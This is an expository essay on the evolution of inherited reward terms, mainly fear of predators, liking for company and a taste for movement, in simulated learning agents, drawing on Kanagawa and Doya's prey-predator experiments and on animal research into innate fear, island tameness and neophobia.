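Selection happens through births and deaths, with no explicit fitness score. At each step, an agent has a chance of dying that rises as it ages and loses energy, and a chance of producing a child that rises with its energy to at most 4 in 10,000. Reproduction takes one parent, and the child appears nearby and receives 40 per cent of the parent's energy. In the fear study, prey also die when a predator eats them.

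### Four inherited weights

In outline, the reward of a prey agent is

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + w_{\text{move}}\,|a| + w_{\text{prey}}\,v_{\text{prey}} + w_{\text{pred}}\,v_{\text{pred}}$$

Here n is the amount of food eaten on this step, |a| is the strength of the agent's push, and the two v terms measure how much its sensors detect of other prey and of predators. The agent inherits the four weights from its parent with small random changes, and they stay the same for life. Predators have evolving weights of the same kind.

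A newborn's policy is a randomly initialised neural network, so it inherits no behaviour and must learn everything by PPO. This removes the shielding that Ackley and Littman observed, because if a reward weight favours approaching predators, each new generation will learn to approach them.

None of the four reward terms responds to injury, so a prey agent receives no penalty for being caught by a predator, and death ends its learning. It therefore can't learn to avoid predators from pain, as agents could in a world where bites are survivable. An inherited dislike of the sight of predators is the only part of the reward that can directly teach it to avoid them.

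The term is only a rough guide to safety because it penalises seeing a predator rather than being near one. The sensors face forward, so an agent can end the penalty at once by turning round. This helps it flee if it then drives on, but if it stays where it is, it is in as much danger as before. Kanagawa and Doya acknowledge that visual fear also gives little protection against predators coming from behind.

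### Fear in some runs and attraction in others

The researchers ran the world for 10.24 million steps with each of five random seeds. Each run produced about 470 to 500 generations of prey, so a generation took roughly 21,000 steps. If agents updated their policies every 1,024 steps, as in the 2024 model, a typical parent had made only about 20 updates by the time it reproduced. With so few updates, selection favours weights that help agents learn something useful quickly.

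The weight on seeing predators often became negative, as expected of fear. In seeds 2 and 4, it became positive and the weight on seeing other prey also rose, so the prey in those runs found it rewarding to see both predators and other prey.

Seed 1 produced both outcomes. Kanagawa and Doya traced the prey's family tree and found two lineages living in the same world. One was drawn to other prey and grouped together, while the other disliked the sight of predators and fled. The fearful lineage eventually overtook the grouping one. A population average would have hidden this split, since strong liking in one half and strong dislike in the other average out to indifference. The results also depended on when the runs stopped. The grouping lineage would have been ahead in seed 1 if the run had ended earlier, and seeds 2 and 4 might have turned out differently if they had run longer.

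Fear therefore prevailed in at most three of the five runs, which could have happened by chance. Each run contained many thousands of prey, but those alive at the end shared ancestors and inherited much the same weights, so they aren't independent evidence.

Chance mutation could also have moved the weights a long way. Mutations in the 2024 model follow a Cauchy distribution, which gives mostly small changes and a few very large ones, with a scale of 0.02. The sum of n such changes follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.02n. Over 480 generations the scale reaches

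$$480 \times 0.02 = 9.6$$

Half of all values drawn from a Cauchy distribution lie further from zero than its scale. Without the model's cap of 10 in either direction, a weight that made no difference to survival would therefore have had an even chance of drifting by more than 9.6. In 2024, Kanagawa and Doya checked for such drift by comparing the evolved weights with a random walk of mutations. The weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs, which drift would not produce. Kanagawa and Doya report no such comparison for fear. If the mutations were of similar size, the positive weights in seeds 2 and 4 might be adaptations or accidents that selection was too weak to remove.

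Selection may have been weak. In the 2025 version of the study, predators with medium-sized mouths ate only about 1 per cent of the prey. If predators did no other harm, an agent that never got caught would leave roughly 1 per cent more children than average. By the calculation in the last section, a new reward with an advantage that small has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving.

### Grouping as an alternative to fear

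Kanagawa and Doya regard the liking for other prey as a social reward that protects its carriers by bringing them together. In the 2025 version, lineages that feared predators almost always liked other prey too, and many descended from ancestors that had liked both predators and prey. They concluded that fear did not evolve in that world unless the social reward was there first. The rival lineages in seed 1 of the revised version fit this sequence less well, because fear and the social reward competed there as defences.

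Grouping can protect an animal that does nothing to help its neighbours. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined an animal's "domain of danger" as the area around it in which a predator would be closer to it than to any other target. An animal that moves in among others shrinks its own domain, usually to their disadvantage. If every animal does this, they form what Hamilton called a selfish herd.

Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) found in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* that such herds evolve only against some kinds of predator. Their prey inherited complete behaviour rules and learned nothing. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. Prey dispersed when nothing attacked them. Attacks from outside the group produced tight swarms in under 1,000 generations, while attacks at random places took more than 5,000. When the attacks also often struck the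 densest part of the group, killing everything near the target, swarming did not evolve.

Olson and colleagues then let predators evolve alongside the prey. In one version, attacks were less likely to succeed when the target was more crowded. For example, a predator had a 20 per cent chance of catching a prey agent with four others close by. After 1,200 generations, these prey had an average of 26.2 (± 2.3) others close by, compared with 3.9 (± 0.8) when crowding gave no protection. With 100 repetitions, a difference this large is not plausibly due to chance. The default result of the fear study came from five seeds, so it could still be due to chance.

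In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012), predators had more trouble catching prey when many were in view. An average of 34.7 prey survived in the swarms that evolved under these conditions, compared with 25.5 when predators could not be confused. The evolved behaviour suggested that prey could have come to swarm without being able to sense predators. Such prey would have an effective defence against predators without a danger term or inborn flight.

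A reward for seeing other prey isn't necessary for grouping, at least in animals that survive an attack. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, gave learning prey a reward of −1 when a predator caught them, along with small penalties for moving. The reward did not depend on other prey. Over 2,000 episodes, the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22 to 19 per cent of the size of the world, and a measure of how well neighbours' headings matched rose from 0.65, about what random headings would give, to 0.82. The trained prey still moved in alignment after the researchers removed the predators.

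The penalty that Li and colleagues used works like pain, since it comes at the moment of contact. Their prey stayed in the world after being caught and could learn from it. In the fear study, being caught killed the prey and nothing in their reward reflected it, so they could not learn from capture. An inherited liking for company may have taken the place of that learning.

Grouping may also be advantageous because children appear near their parents, so many of an agent's neighbours are likely to be relatives. A reward that keeps relatives together could spread partly by protecting other carriers of the same weights, although relatives that stay together also compete for the same food.

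More recent work on flocking also suggests that running from a predator is not always the best defence. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) evolved six movement tendencies in simulated prey, three for flocking and three for escape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. They measured success by how many of 100 prey survived. Against a predator that chased the nearest prey, the strength of the tendency to move directly away from it fell to between 0 and 0.2. In three of five trials, the best prey kept to their starting formation and ignored the predator. The predator ate them one at a time, and the survivors were those it had not reached when the simulation ended.

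Prey evolved much stronger escape tendencies against a predator that aimed for the centre of the flock, where there were often no prey to catch. But van Haren and colleagues started every simulation from the same evenly spaced formation, so doing nothing may work well only for prey that start that way. They also scored the survival of the whole group, which can favour behaviour that a selfish individual would abandon. Their five trials against the same predator often ended with different combinations of tendencies, much as runs with different random seeds did in the fear study. Several defences may work about equally well, so which one evolves may depend partly on chance.

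### Better hunters and richer food

Kanagawa and Doya varied the predators to see when fear would be strongest. The table gives results from the 2025 version, including its experiment with pits instead of predators.

| Hazard | Prey's weight on seeing the hazard | Prey's weight on seeing one another | Average number of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators with small mouths | Less negative than with large mouths | Negative | 308 |
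| Predators with medium mouths | Negative in some lineages, positive in others | Mostly positive | 276 |
| Predators with large mouths | More negative than with smaller mouths | – | 263 |
| Predators whose rewards do not evolve | More often negative than positive | Mostly negative | 319 |
| Pits | Positive | Negative | 363 |

A predator with a larger mouth can catch prey over a wider angle, and prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths. These prey also had a more negative weight on movement, which the researchers attribute to a greater need to save energy. When predators had small mouths, prey came to dislike one another. The researchers suggest that in a safer and more crowded world, agents do better by staying in empty areas, where they can reproduce more easily.

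There were about 15 per cent fewer prey when predators had the largest mouths than when they had the smallest. That is a large drop for predators that eat so few, although the 1 per cent figure applies only to medium mouths. Perhaps predators do most of their harm indirectly, by keeping prey away from food. If so, responding well to predators helps prey more than we would expect from the number killed.

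In another experiment, the predators' weights stayed close to zero throughout. These predators could still learn, but they had almost no reward to learn from, so they caught fewer prey and wasted more energy. Even so, the prey evolved fear more consistently than they did against predators that evolved, and they did so without evolving any liking for other prey.

The likely reason is that fear is useful only if fleeing works. Prey that disliked predators were less likely to be eaten by the poor hunters, but Kanagawa and Doya did not find this relationship with the evolved hunters. They also suggest that a chasing predator may drive prey toward food, which could explain why prey that liked predators did not have fewer children when the predators were good hunters. Olson and colleagues found something similar for grouping, which evolved in their world only if the predators were faster than the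 prey, since prey that can outrun a predator have less need of a group.

So fear doesn't always increase with danger. A larger predator mouth favours fear because the prey's mistakes do more harm. But if the predator hunts more skilfully, fleeing works less well, which favours some other defence. The two experiments varied mouth size and hunting skill separately, and each has too few runs to show when one effect outweighs the other.

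The revised version also varied the food supply. More food reduced the share of prey that feared predators, while less food made the weight on seeing other prey more negative. Both results would make sense if grouping and fear are alternative defences. When food is plentiful, prey can group together for protection without going hungry, but when it is scarce they compete for it, so they keep apart and need some other defence.

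However, the researchers excluded runs that ended in extinction, keeping only 5 of 13 in the richest setting, which may have biased the comparison. If plentiful food sometimes supports so many skilful predators that they wipe out their prey, the excluded runs would be the ones with the strongest selection for fear. Prey in the richest setting would then look less fearful even if food had no effect on fear. The bias could also run the other way, if fearful prey were better at avoiding extinction. Reporting the weights in the eight excluded runs up to the point of collapse would help to show whether either bias occurred.

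### Pits that attracted their victims

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the predators with stationary pits. In the revised version, an agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, equal to ten pieces of food on the scale of the 2024 model. A weight on seeing pits replaced the weight on seeing predators. This new weight became positive in all five reported seeds, so the agents evolved to find the sight of a pit attractive. If the sign were random, all five runs would agree about one time in sixteen.

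Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to food gathering around the pits. New food appears everywhere with equal probability, but agents quickly eat whatever lies in safe areas, where most of them live. Food that lands near a pit stays there longer. The edge of a pit is therefore often the best place to find food, and an agent that likes the sight of pits will learn to go there.

Selection can favour an attraction to pits even if it shortens lives. Suppose a cautious agent lives for 20,000 steps and has one child. A bolder agent eats so well beside the pits that it reproduces twice as fast, but falls shorten its life by a third. It has about 1.33 children on average, so its attraction to pits spreads. In the 2025 version, prey with a stronger liking for pits did have more children, although more than 80 per cent of all agents died by running into pits.

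The attraction to pits resembles the Cyber Rodents' liking for the sight of batteries. Pits mark where food is, so a reward for seeing them guides a newborn that has not yet learned where to eat. As in the example of the two feeding places, the advantage also depends on what other agents do. Food is left near the pits because most agents stay away, so the surplus should shrink as the attraction spreads. Evidently, it had not shrunk enough to remove the attraction by the end of the runs.

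The researchers infer from the contrast between pits and predators that active hunting played an important role in the evolution of fear. The experiment can't establish this because, unlike predators, pits do limited damage instead of killing, stay still and have food around them. Any of these differences could explain the lack of fear of pits.

The food seems the most likely cause, because it explains why the agents were attracted to pits rather than merely indifferent to them. Limited damage is less convincing, because pits were involved in most deaths in the 2025 version, whereas predators ate about one prey agent in a hundred. Selection therefore had far more opportunity to act against carelessness around pits than around predators. Agents also could not learn from a fall, since their reward took no account of lost energy. Only the inherited weight could have protected them, and it evolved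 to attract them to pits.

Even so, mild harm may not produce a reliable aversion on its own. Kanagawa and Doya had earlier added poisonous food that cost energy, scattered evenly over the surface. Agents could tell it apart from normal food and inherited a separate weight for eating it. That weight varied between runs, while the weight on normal food was consistently positive. The poison was neither deadly nor surrounded by extra food, so the small loss of energy apparently created only weak selection pressure.

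The researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing one feature of the pits at a time. If they removed the leftover food around the pits and the attraction disappeared, food would be the cause. They could then make the pits deadly or let them drift, to see whether either change is enough to produce fear. A randomly drifting pit would be especially informative because it would move like a predator without hunting.

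### Whether a taste for movement is curiosity

The fear study cannot show how curiosity and fear evolve together, because its reward has no novelty term. The closest term is the weight on movement. A positive weight rewards an agent for pushing hard, and an agent that moves about is more likely to find something new.

In 2024, Kanagawa and Doya found that the movement weight became strongly positive in two of five runs and slightly negative in the other three. They had expected only negative values, which would save energy, as fatigue does in animals. They guessed that a liking for movement helps newborn agents explore by giving them a reason to move before they have found any food, but that it could get in the way once they have learned to forage.

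That last problem looks serious given the size of the rewards. With full force on both sides, |a| is about 113, and the 2024 model multiplies it by 0.01 before applying the weight. An agent with a movement weight of 1 would therefore receive about 1.13 for each step at full power. Most of the evolved food weights were above 4, and agents ate roughly once in 1,000 steps. At a food weight of 4, an agent would earn more reward from four steps at full power than from eating once, so it would have little reason to slow down or turn for food.

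A movement reward also does not meet the definition of a novelty term, because it is the same in a familiar corner as in a place the agent has never visited. An agent could collect it for its whole life by driving in circles. Unlike the recency reward in the corridors, it gives the agent no reason to go anywhere new.

One of the 2024 experiments gives further evidence against the curiosity interpretation. The researchers clustered the food in one corner and moved the cluster to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 pieces. The movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, even though exploration should be especially valuable when every known feeding place eventually runs out. Their explanation is that learning matters more when food is clustered, and that agents that learn well benefit from saving energy.

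In the fear study, the movement weight likewise seems to depend on how much activity helps or harms the agent. It fell in prey when predators had large mouths. In predators, it tended to rise as their mouths became smaller, presumably because a predator that catches less per encounter has to cover more ground.

A direct test would give prey a fifth inherited weight, on the recency feature from the corridor experiments or another measure of how new a place is to the agent. Selection could then set attraction to new places and fear of predators separately, in a world where exploring can get an agent killed. Moving the food from time to time would make exploration more valuable, and larger mouths would make it more dangerous. Varying both would show whether the two weights rise together or one rises as the other falls.

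## Why deadly hazards favour an inborn aversion

An agent whose learning ends when it dies, like the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's world, cannot learn from being eaten. An animal that survives a bad meal can learn to value that food less, but one killed in an attack has no later choices to improve. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya conclude that an innate fear of predators is necessary for survival. The premise is right, but whether the conclusion holds depends on how deadly the hazard is, how long the animal would otherwise live and what else it can inherit besides a reward function.

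### Two feeding sites

Suppose an animal makes 1,000 feeding visits in a full life and chooses between two sites each time. The safe site gives 1 unit of food per visit. The risky site gives 2, but on 5 visits in 100 a predator kills the animal there. Let p be the chance of death per visit and N the number of visits in a full life. An animal that always chooses the risky site eats on average

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-p)^k = \frac{2\,[\,1-(1-p)^N\,]}{p}$$

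units. With p = 0.05 and N = 1,000, this comes to 40 units, from an average of 20 visits. An animal that always chooses the safe site eats 1,000.

A learner rewarded only for food will still come to prefer the risky site. Every visit it survives brings 2 units, so its estimate for that site approaches 2, compared with 1 for the safe site. The only visit that could correct the estimate kills the learner. Selection across lives can correct the preference, because animals that avoid the site live longer and leave more offspring. An animal that inherits a penalty of more than 1 for visiting the risky site values that site at less than 1, so it learns to choose the safe one.

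Any penalty above 1 reverses the preference, so selection would determine the penalty's sign and minimum but not its exact size. This may be one reason the strength of fear varied so much among Kanagawa and Doya's prey. In one run, many of the prey born near the end had weights for seeing predators anywhere between −40 and 0.

The result changes if an attack takes food from the animal but never kills it. If an attack takes 10 units, the risky site yields 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units per visit and is the better site. If an attack takes 30 units, the site yields only 0.5, but a learner whose reward counts the losses can discover this for itself.

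| | Attacks kill | Attacks cost 10 units | Attacks cost 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from 1,000 visits planned to the safe site | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Food from 1,000 visits planned to the risky site | 40 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Site that a learner rewarded for net food comes to prefer | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| Effect of an inborn penalty above 1 | Large gain | Loss of up to 500 units | Saves the cost of finding out |

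The pits that attracted agents in Kanagawa and Doya's experiment belong somewhere between the first two columns, because a fall could kill a hungry agent but some agents survived three or four falls.

A deadly site is sometimes worth visiting. In a life of 32 visits or fewer, an animal that always goes to the risky site eats more on average than one that always goes to the safe site, because it has few future meals to lose. But in a long life, a very small risk is enough to make the site a bad choice. Over 1,000 visits, twice the food does not make up for the danger if the site kills on more than about 1.6 visits in 1,000. At that rate, an animal has an even chance of making more than 430 visits without any sign of danger.

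The argument also requires that learning really does end at death. In most reinforcement-learning experiments, an agent that "dies" starts a new episode with its value estimates intact. Suppose the learner at the two sites could restart in this way, with a discount factor of 0.99. Feeding at the safe site indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. One visit to the risky site followed by a return to the safe one is worth

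$$2 + 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 100 \approx 96$$

A learner rewarded only for food would therefore come to prefer the safe site after enough deaths. Hand-designed fear signals can speed this up, as in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), where a separate network learns to recognise states that shortly precede a catastrophe and penalises the agent for entering them. But that network has to learn from catastrophes, whereas an evolved danger term is present before an animal first meets the hazard.

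### The price of a risk

The expected food loss from visiting the risky site is the chance of dying multiplied by the food the animal would otherwise still eat. At the start of life, this loss is about 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, far more than the one extra unit the visit brings. Near the end of life, the expected loss is almost zero.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a reward for an agent whose only goal is to stay alive as long as possible:

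$$r_t = \log P(A_{t+1}=1 \mid s_t)$$

Here A = 1 means the agent is alive, so the reward is the logarithm of its chance of surviving the next step. The chances of surviving successive steps multiply, and logarithms turn that product into a sum of rewards, which a reinforcement learner maximises. A visit to the safe site gives a reward of 0, and a visit to the risky one gives log 0.95, or about −0.051. Twenty risky visits add up to −1.03, which corresponds to a 36 per cent chance of surviving them all.

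Yoshida tested this reward on a three-by-three grid with two edible objects. One recharged the agent's battery, and the other halved its chance of surviving the next step. The agent learned to survive because the reward reflects the risk rather than the outcome, so an agent that eats the harmful object and survives is still penalized.

But the formula assumes that the agent, or its body, already has the probability of survival. A newborn can't learn that probability from experience without risking its life. Selection can approximate it with a danger term, which penalises things that often preceded death in earlier generations.

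### Frequent false alarms

Animals usually have to act on uncertain signs of danger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, works out how sensitive a defence should be. Suppose an animal hears a noise that may or may not come from a lion. Running away costs 100 calories and protects it completely, and failing to run from a real lion costs 10,000. It should run whenever

$$p(\text{lion}) > \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01$$

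If the animal hears 100 noises that each have a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion, running from all of them burns 10,000 calories and prevents, on average, one attack that would have done harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. At this threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), used more extreme figures, in which a flight burns 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to 300,000. The threshold is then one in 1,000, and at that threshold 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary.

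These proportions apply only to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so fewer than 99 per cent of all flights are false alarms, although the 2018 article gives that figure for responses in general. Better information also reduces false alarms by helping the animal tell a lion from a harmless noise.

The calculation also assumes that running always works. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

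Learning from experience would tend to remove a defence this sensitive, because an animal that ignored faint noises would usually save energy and come to no harm, as on the quiet swamp crossings that Samuelson and Swinkels describe. A danger term persists despite such experience, so a well-adapted one will look too strong to anyone who watches only a few harmless encounters.

### Fear without a history of harm

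Many animals react defensively to threats that have never hurt them. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) reviews the evidence in rodents. Some single molecules are enough to cause fear, including one from fox faeces and another from carnivore urine. *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* notes that laboratory rodents still fear cats and snakes after generations without encountering them. The study also links fear of predator odour to a gene, *Trpa1*, as one would expect if the response is inherited.

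Mice also flee or freeze when a dark disc expands on a screen above them, as the shadow of a diving hawk would. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice ran to a refuge on 75 per cent of trials when the disc appeared overhead, typically within half a second. When it appeared at the side, they ran to it on 53 per cent of trials and took nearly two seconds. According to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response*, researchers have also used looming tests with zebrafish and locusts.

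Such responses need not be fully formed at birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022) tested mice that had never seen the expanding disc. Three-week-old mice escaped on 18 per cent of trials and four-week-olds on 66 per cent. Four-week-olds that had spent the previous week in darkness escaped on only 22 per cent of trials and froze more often than mice kept in normal light. Ordinary visual experience therefore affected which defence the mice used, but they did not need to have been attacked to defend themselves.

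A reflex could produce the same behaviour, so none of this is yet evidence of a danger term in the reward function. The fastest responses to a looming shadow begin within a quarter of a second, which Silva and colleagues suggest leaves little time for processing in the brain. Unlike a reflex, a danger term would also teach the animal to avoid whatever leads to the hazard.

Silva and colleagues describe learning of this kind, in which an animal that meets a predator or its smell can come to fear the place, even if it suffered no harm there. The smell works like a negative reward in the two-site example, making a neutral place worth avoiding. The review proposes that the brain's defence circuits send a teaching signal to areas involved in memory, though the details are still hypothetical. Different threats mostly trigger immediate responses through separate circuits, but the fear memories seem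 to depend on a shared system. Rodents therefore probably have both reflexes and something close to a danger term.

The review also suggests that animals need pain as well as innate fear because pain is a more general signal, which presumably evolved to help them avoid dangers that their innate fears do not cover. This makes sense if pain helps an animal avoid harm that it can survive, while innate fear protects it from hazards that it must avoid from the start.

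### Losing fear on islands

If deadly hazards maintain inborn aversions, those aversions should weaken where the hazards disappear. Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people come very close. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this observation in 66 lizard species by comparing how close a researcher could walk before the lizard fled. Island species let the researcher come closer than mainland species did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. The comparison accounted for the lizards' body size and the researcher's walking speed.

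Remote islands tend to have fewer predators, but they differ from the mainland in other ways too. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no direct evidence that reduced predation causes tameness. Not all island animals are tame, either. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes island rattlesnakes that are unusually defensive.

A conservation project provides a better test of inheritance. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to a predator-free Australian island to protect them from poisonous cane toads. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, later exposed quolls to the scents of cats and dingoes. Wild mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the scents, but island quolls showed no aversion after only 13 generations without predators.

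The young mainland quolls had not met a predator, so they probably inherited their aversion, unless their mothers had taught it to them. Growing up in safety could in principle partly explain the loss on the island. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* notes that animals in predator-free havens can lose their defences through evolution, changes within a lifetime, or both.

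Defences do not always disappear so quickly. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* describes several that have outlasted the threat. Desert bighorn sheep, for example, still groom as if to remove ticks, although ticks have apparently been absent for thousands of years. Père David's deer have kept similar habits through about 800 years in captivity, perhaps because the whole population descends from 18 animals and so had little genetic variation for selection to act on.

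The two-site example suggests one reason for the difference. If the predator disappears but the feeding site remains, an animal that still avoids the site gets half as much food as it could, and selection will quickly remove the aversion. If the warning sign disappears along with the predator, the aversion does no harm and may persist for a long time. By this reasoning, the quolls' aversion to absent scents should have faded slowly. Perhaps it faded faster because it was part of a more general wariness that interfered with feeding, or because chance had a large effect in a small founding population.

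### Other ways to inherit caution

A danger term has a weakness that a reflex does not, because it changes behaviour only through learning. Suppose a newborn inherits the penalty for visiting the risky site but no policy. It has to go there at least once before it can learn from the penalty, and that visit has a 1 in 20 chance of killing it. If it also chooses a site at random on one visit in ten, it will go to the risky site about 50 times in 1,000 visits, and its chance of surviving 50 such visits is

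$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

A reflex that turned an animal away from a dangerous site would protect it from the first day. A danger term in the reward function works better if it penalises something the animal can sense from a safe distance, such as the sight of a distant predator. The animal can then learn to turn back before it is in much danger.

Another possibility is a low starting estimate for the risky site. Suppose an animal is born with estimates of 0 for the risky site and 1 for the safe one, and updates them with a learning rate of 0.1. It will prefer the safe site at first. But each risky visit that it survives brings 2 units and raises its estimate for the risky site, which passes 1 after seven visits. The animal has about a 70 per cent chance of surviving those seven, after which it prefers the risky site until it dies. A low starting estimate therefore protects an animal that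 never explores, but not one that explores from time to time, as animals with a novelty term tend to do.

Learning can be enough if most attacks are not fatal. Suppose only one attack in ten is fatal. For the risky site to kill on 5 visits in 100, the predator must attack on half of all visits. An animal that finds injuries painful and leaves the site for good after the first attack has a 90 per cent chance of surviving that attack, and will eat about 900 units in its life. An inborn aversion would add only about 100 more. If half of all attacks are fatal, the animal that learns from its first injury eats only about 500 units, and an inborn aversion could double that.

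Evolution can also make an animal learn some fears faster than others. Nesse cites work by Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka (2001) on fears of snakes and spiders, which people acquire particularly quickly. In this "prepared" learning, people inherit a readiness to connect snakes with harm, rather than a penalty for seeing a snake. The readiness gives no protection before the first bad experience, but it could let an animal learn from a single near miss, where an ordinary learner might need several and not survive them.

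That first experience may be someone else's, so one death or warning can protect a whole group. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, point out that social animals can acquire fear from parents or peers. Their simulated agent stores short sequences of images that stand for a parent's warning, each with a known value. It receives a hand-designed fear signal when its recent experience resembles one of these sequences. The signal kept the agent away from situations that would have ended its life without any feedback.

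Learning from others may still depend on an inborn aversion to signals from other animals, rather than to the hazard itself. Silva and colleagues describe a small organ in the rodent nose that detects odours from injured members of the same species. Mice also flee or freeze when they hear ultrasound in the range that rats use for alarm cries. If such signals work as penalties, they can teach an animal to avoid a hazard that none of its ancestors met, which a danger term for one predator's smell can't do.

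Kanagawa and Doya's simulation excludes most of these alternatives, because its agents can inherit caution only through their reward weights. A negative weight on predators is therefore evidence that inherited caution was useful, but not that caution would evolve in the reward function if it could also evolve elsewhere. In Ackley and Littman's world, agents inherited both an evaluation and a starting policy, so the policy could come to produce the cautious behaviour itself, and the evaluation could then decay.

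A researcher could test which mechanism selection favours by letting agents inherit a starting policy, starting value estimates and reward weights together, then erasing each in turn and checking whether the agents still avoid the hazard.

### Curiosity and fear can vary separately

Research on animals suggests that attraction to new things (neophilia) and fear of them (neophobia) are separate responses, not opposite ends of one scale. Biologists usually measure neophobia by how much longer an animal takes to feed when a strange object is next to its food, and neophilia by how soon it approaches the object, or how long it handles it, when there is no food. *Neophilia in wolves and dogs* treats the two as independent motivations, since an animal may not fear a new object but still not be attracted to it. *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds* likewise attributes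 them to different processes. According to *Seizing opportunities*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, different selection pressures drive the two responses, and different genes may regulate them.

Neophobia is harder to measure than to define, because an animal that feeds quickly beside a strange object may be fearless or just very hungry. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* discusses a study that found no neophobia in wild rats, and suggests that the food may have attracted them strongly enough to override their fear.

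Neophobia, the aversion to new things, applies to harmless objects as well as dangerous ones, so in a reward function it corresponds to a negative weight on novelty rather than to a danger term. A single novelty weight could represent only the balance between neophobia and neophilia, the attraction to new things. If the two can change independently, a search for reward functions that imitate animals may need a separate term for each, as well as a danger term for particular hazards.

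Evidence suggests that predators change whether natural selection favours exploration or caution. *Predator-driven natural selection on risk-taking behavior in anole lizards* (Lapiedra et al., 2018) compared small lizards on islands with and without a larger predatory lizard. Selection favoured exploratory behaviour on the islands without the predator. On the islands with it, selection favoured a specific form of caution, avoiding the ground where the predator hunted, and acted more strongly on behaviour than on body shape. The experiment measured behaviour and survival, so it can't show whether the lizards differed in what they found rewarding.

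### The missing joint test

The corresponding experiment on reward functions would place agents in a world with a deadly hazard they can perceive, and let a search set both a novelty term and a danger term in their reward. A brief literature search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Several came close. In Sorg's cave experiment, the pits were fatal and the reward included a bonus for uncertainty, but the reward search could not add a penalty for pits. The learned reward in Zheng and colleagues' experiment combined curiosity about one object with avoidance of another, but the avoided object caused only a small, survivable loss.

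In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, predators were deadly and visible, and selection could set how much the sight of them counted in the prey's reward. In the revised version, the reward weight on movement stayed positive in prey in all five runs under the default settings, including those in which fear of predators prevailed. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that continuous movement or exploration gave prey an advantage. A liking for activity can therefore evolve together with a fear of predators. The reward had no novelty term, so the simulations don't show whether a liking for novelty can do the same.

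The two feeding sites give some idea of what a joint test might find. Suppose the reward includes the recency feature from the corridor experiments, with a weight of β. An animal that feeds at the safe site every time gets almost no recency reward there, while the reward for going to the neglected risky site rises toward β. For the animal to stay away, the penalty d must satisfy

$$2 + \beta - d < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d > 1 + \beta$$

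With a recency weight of 0.5, for instance, the penalty must exceed 1.5 instead of 1. If exploring is useful elsewhere, perhaps because safe food keeps moving, selection could increase the novelty and danger terms together, with the danger term remaining stronger. The animal would then be curious about everything except the hazard.

This works only if the animal can recognise the risky site. If deadly and safe sites look alike, a penalty on one also falls on the other, and the search can reduce the danger only by making the animal less willing to try any new site. The novelty weight should then fall as the hazard becomes more deadly, and might become negative. Running the same search with and without a visible mark on the deadly sites could test both predictions.
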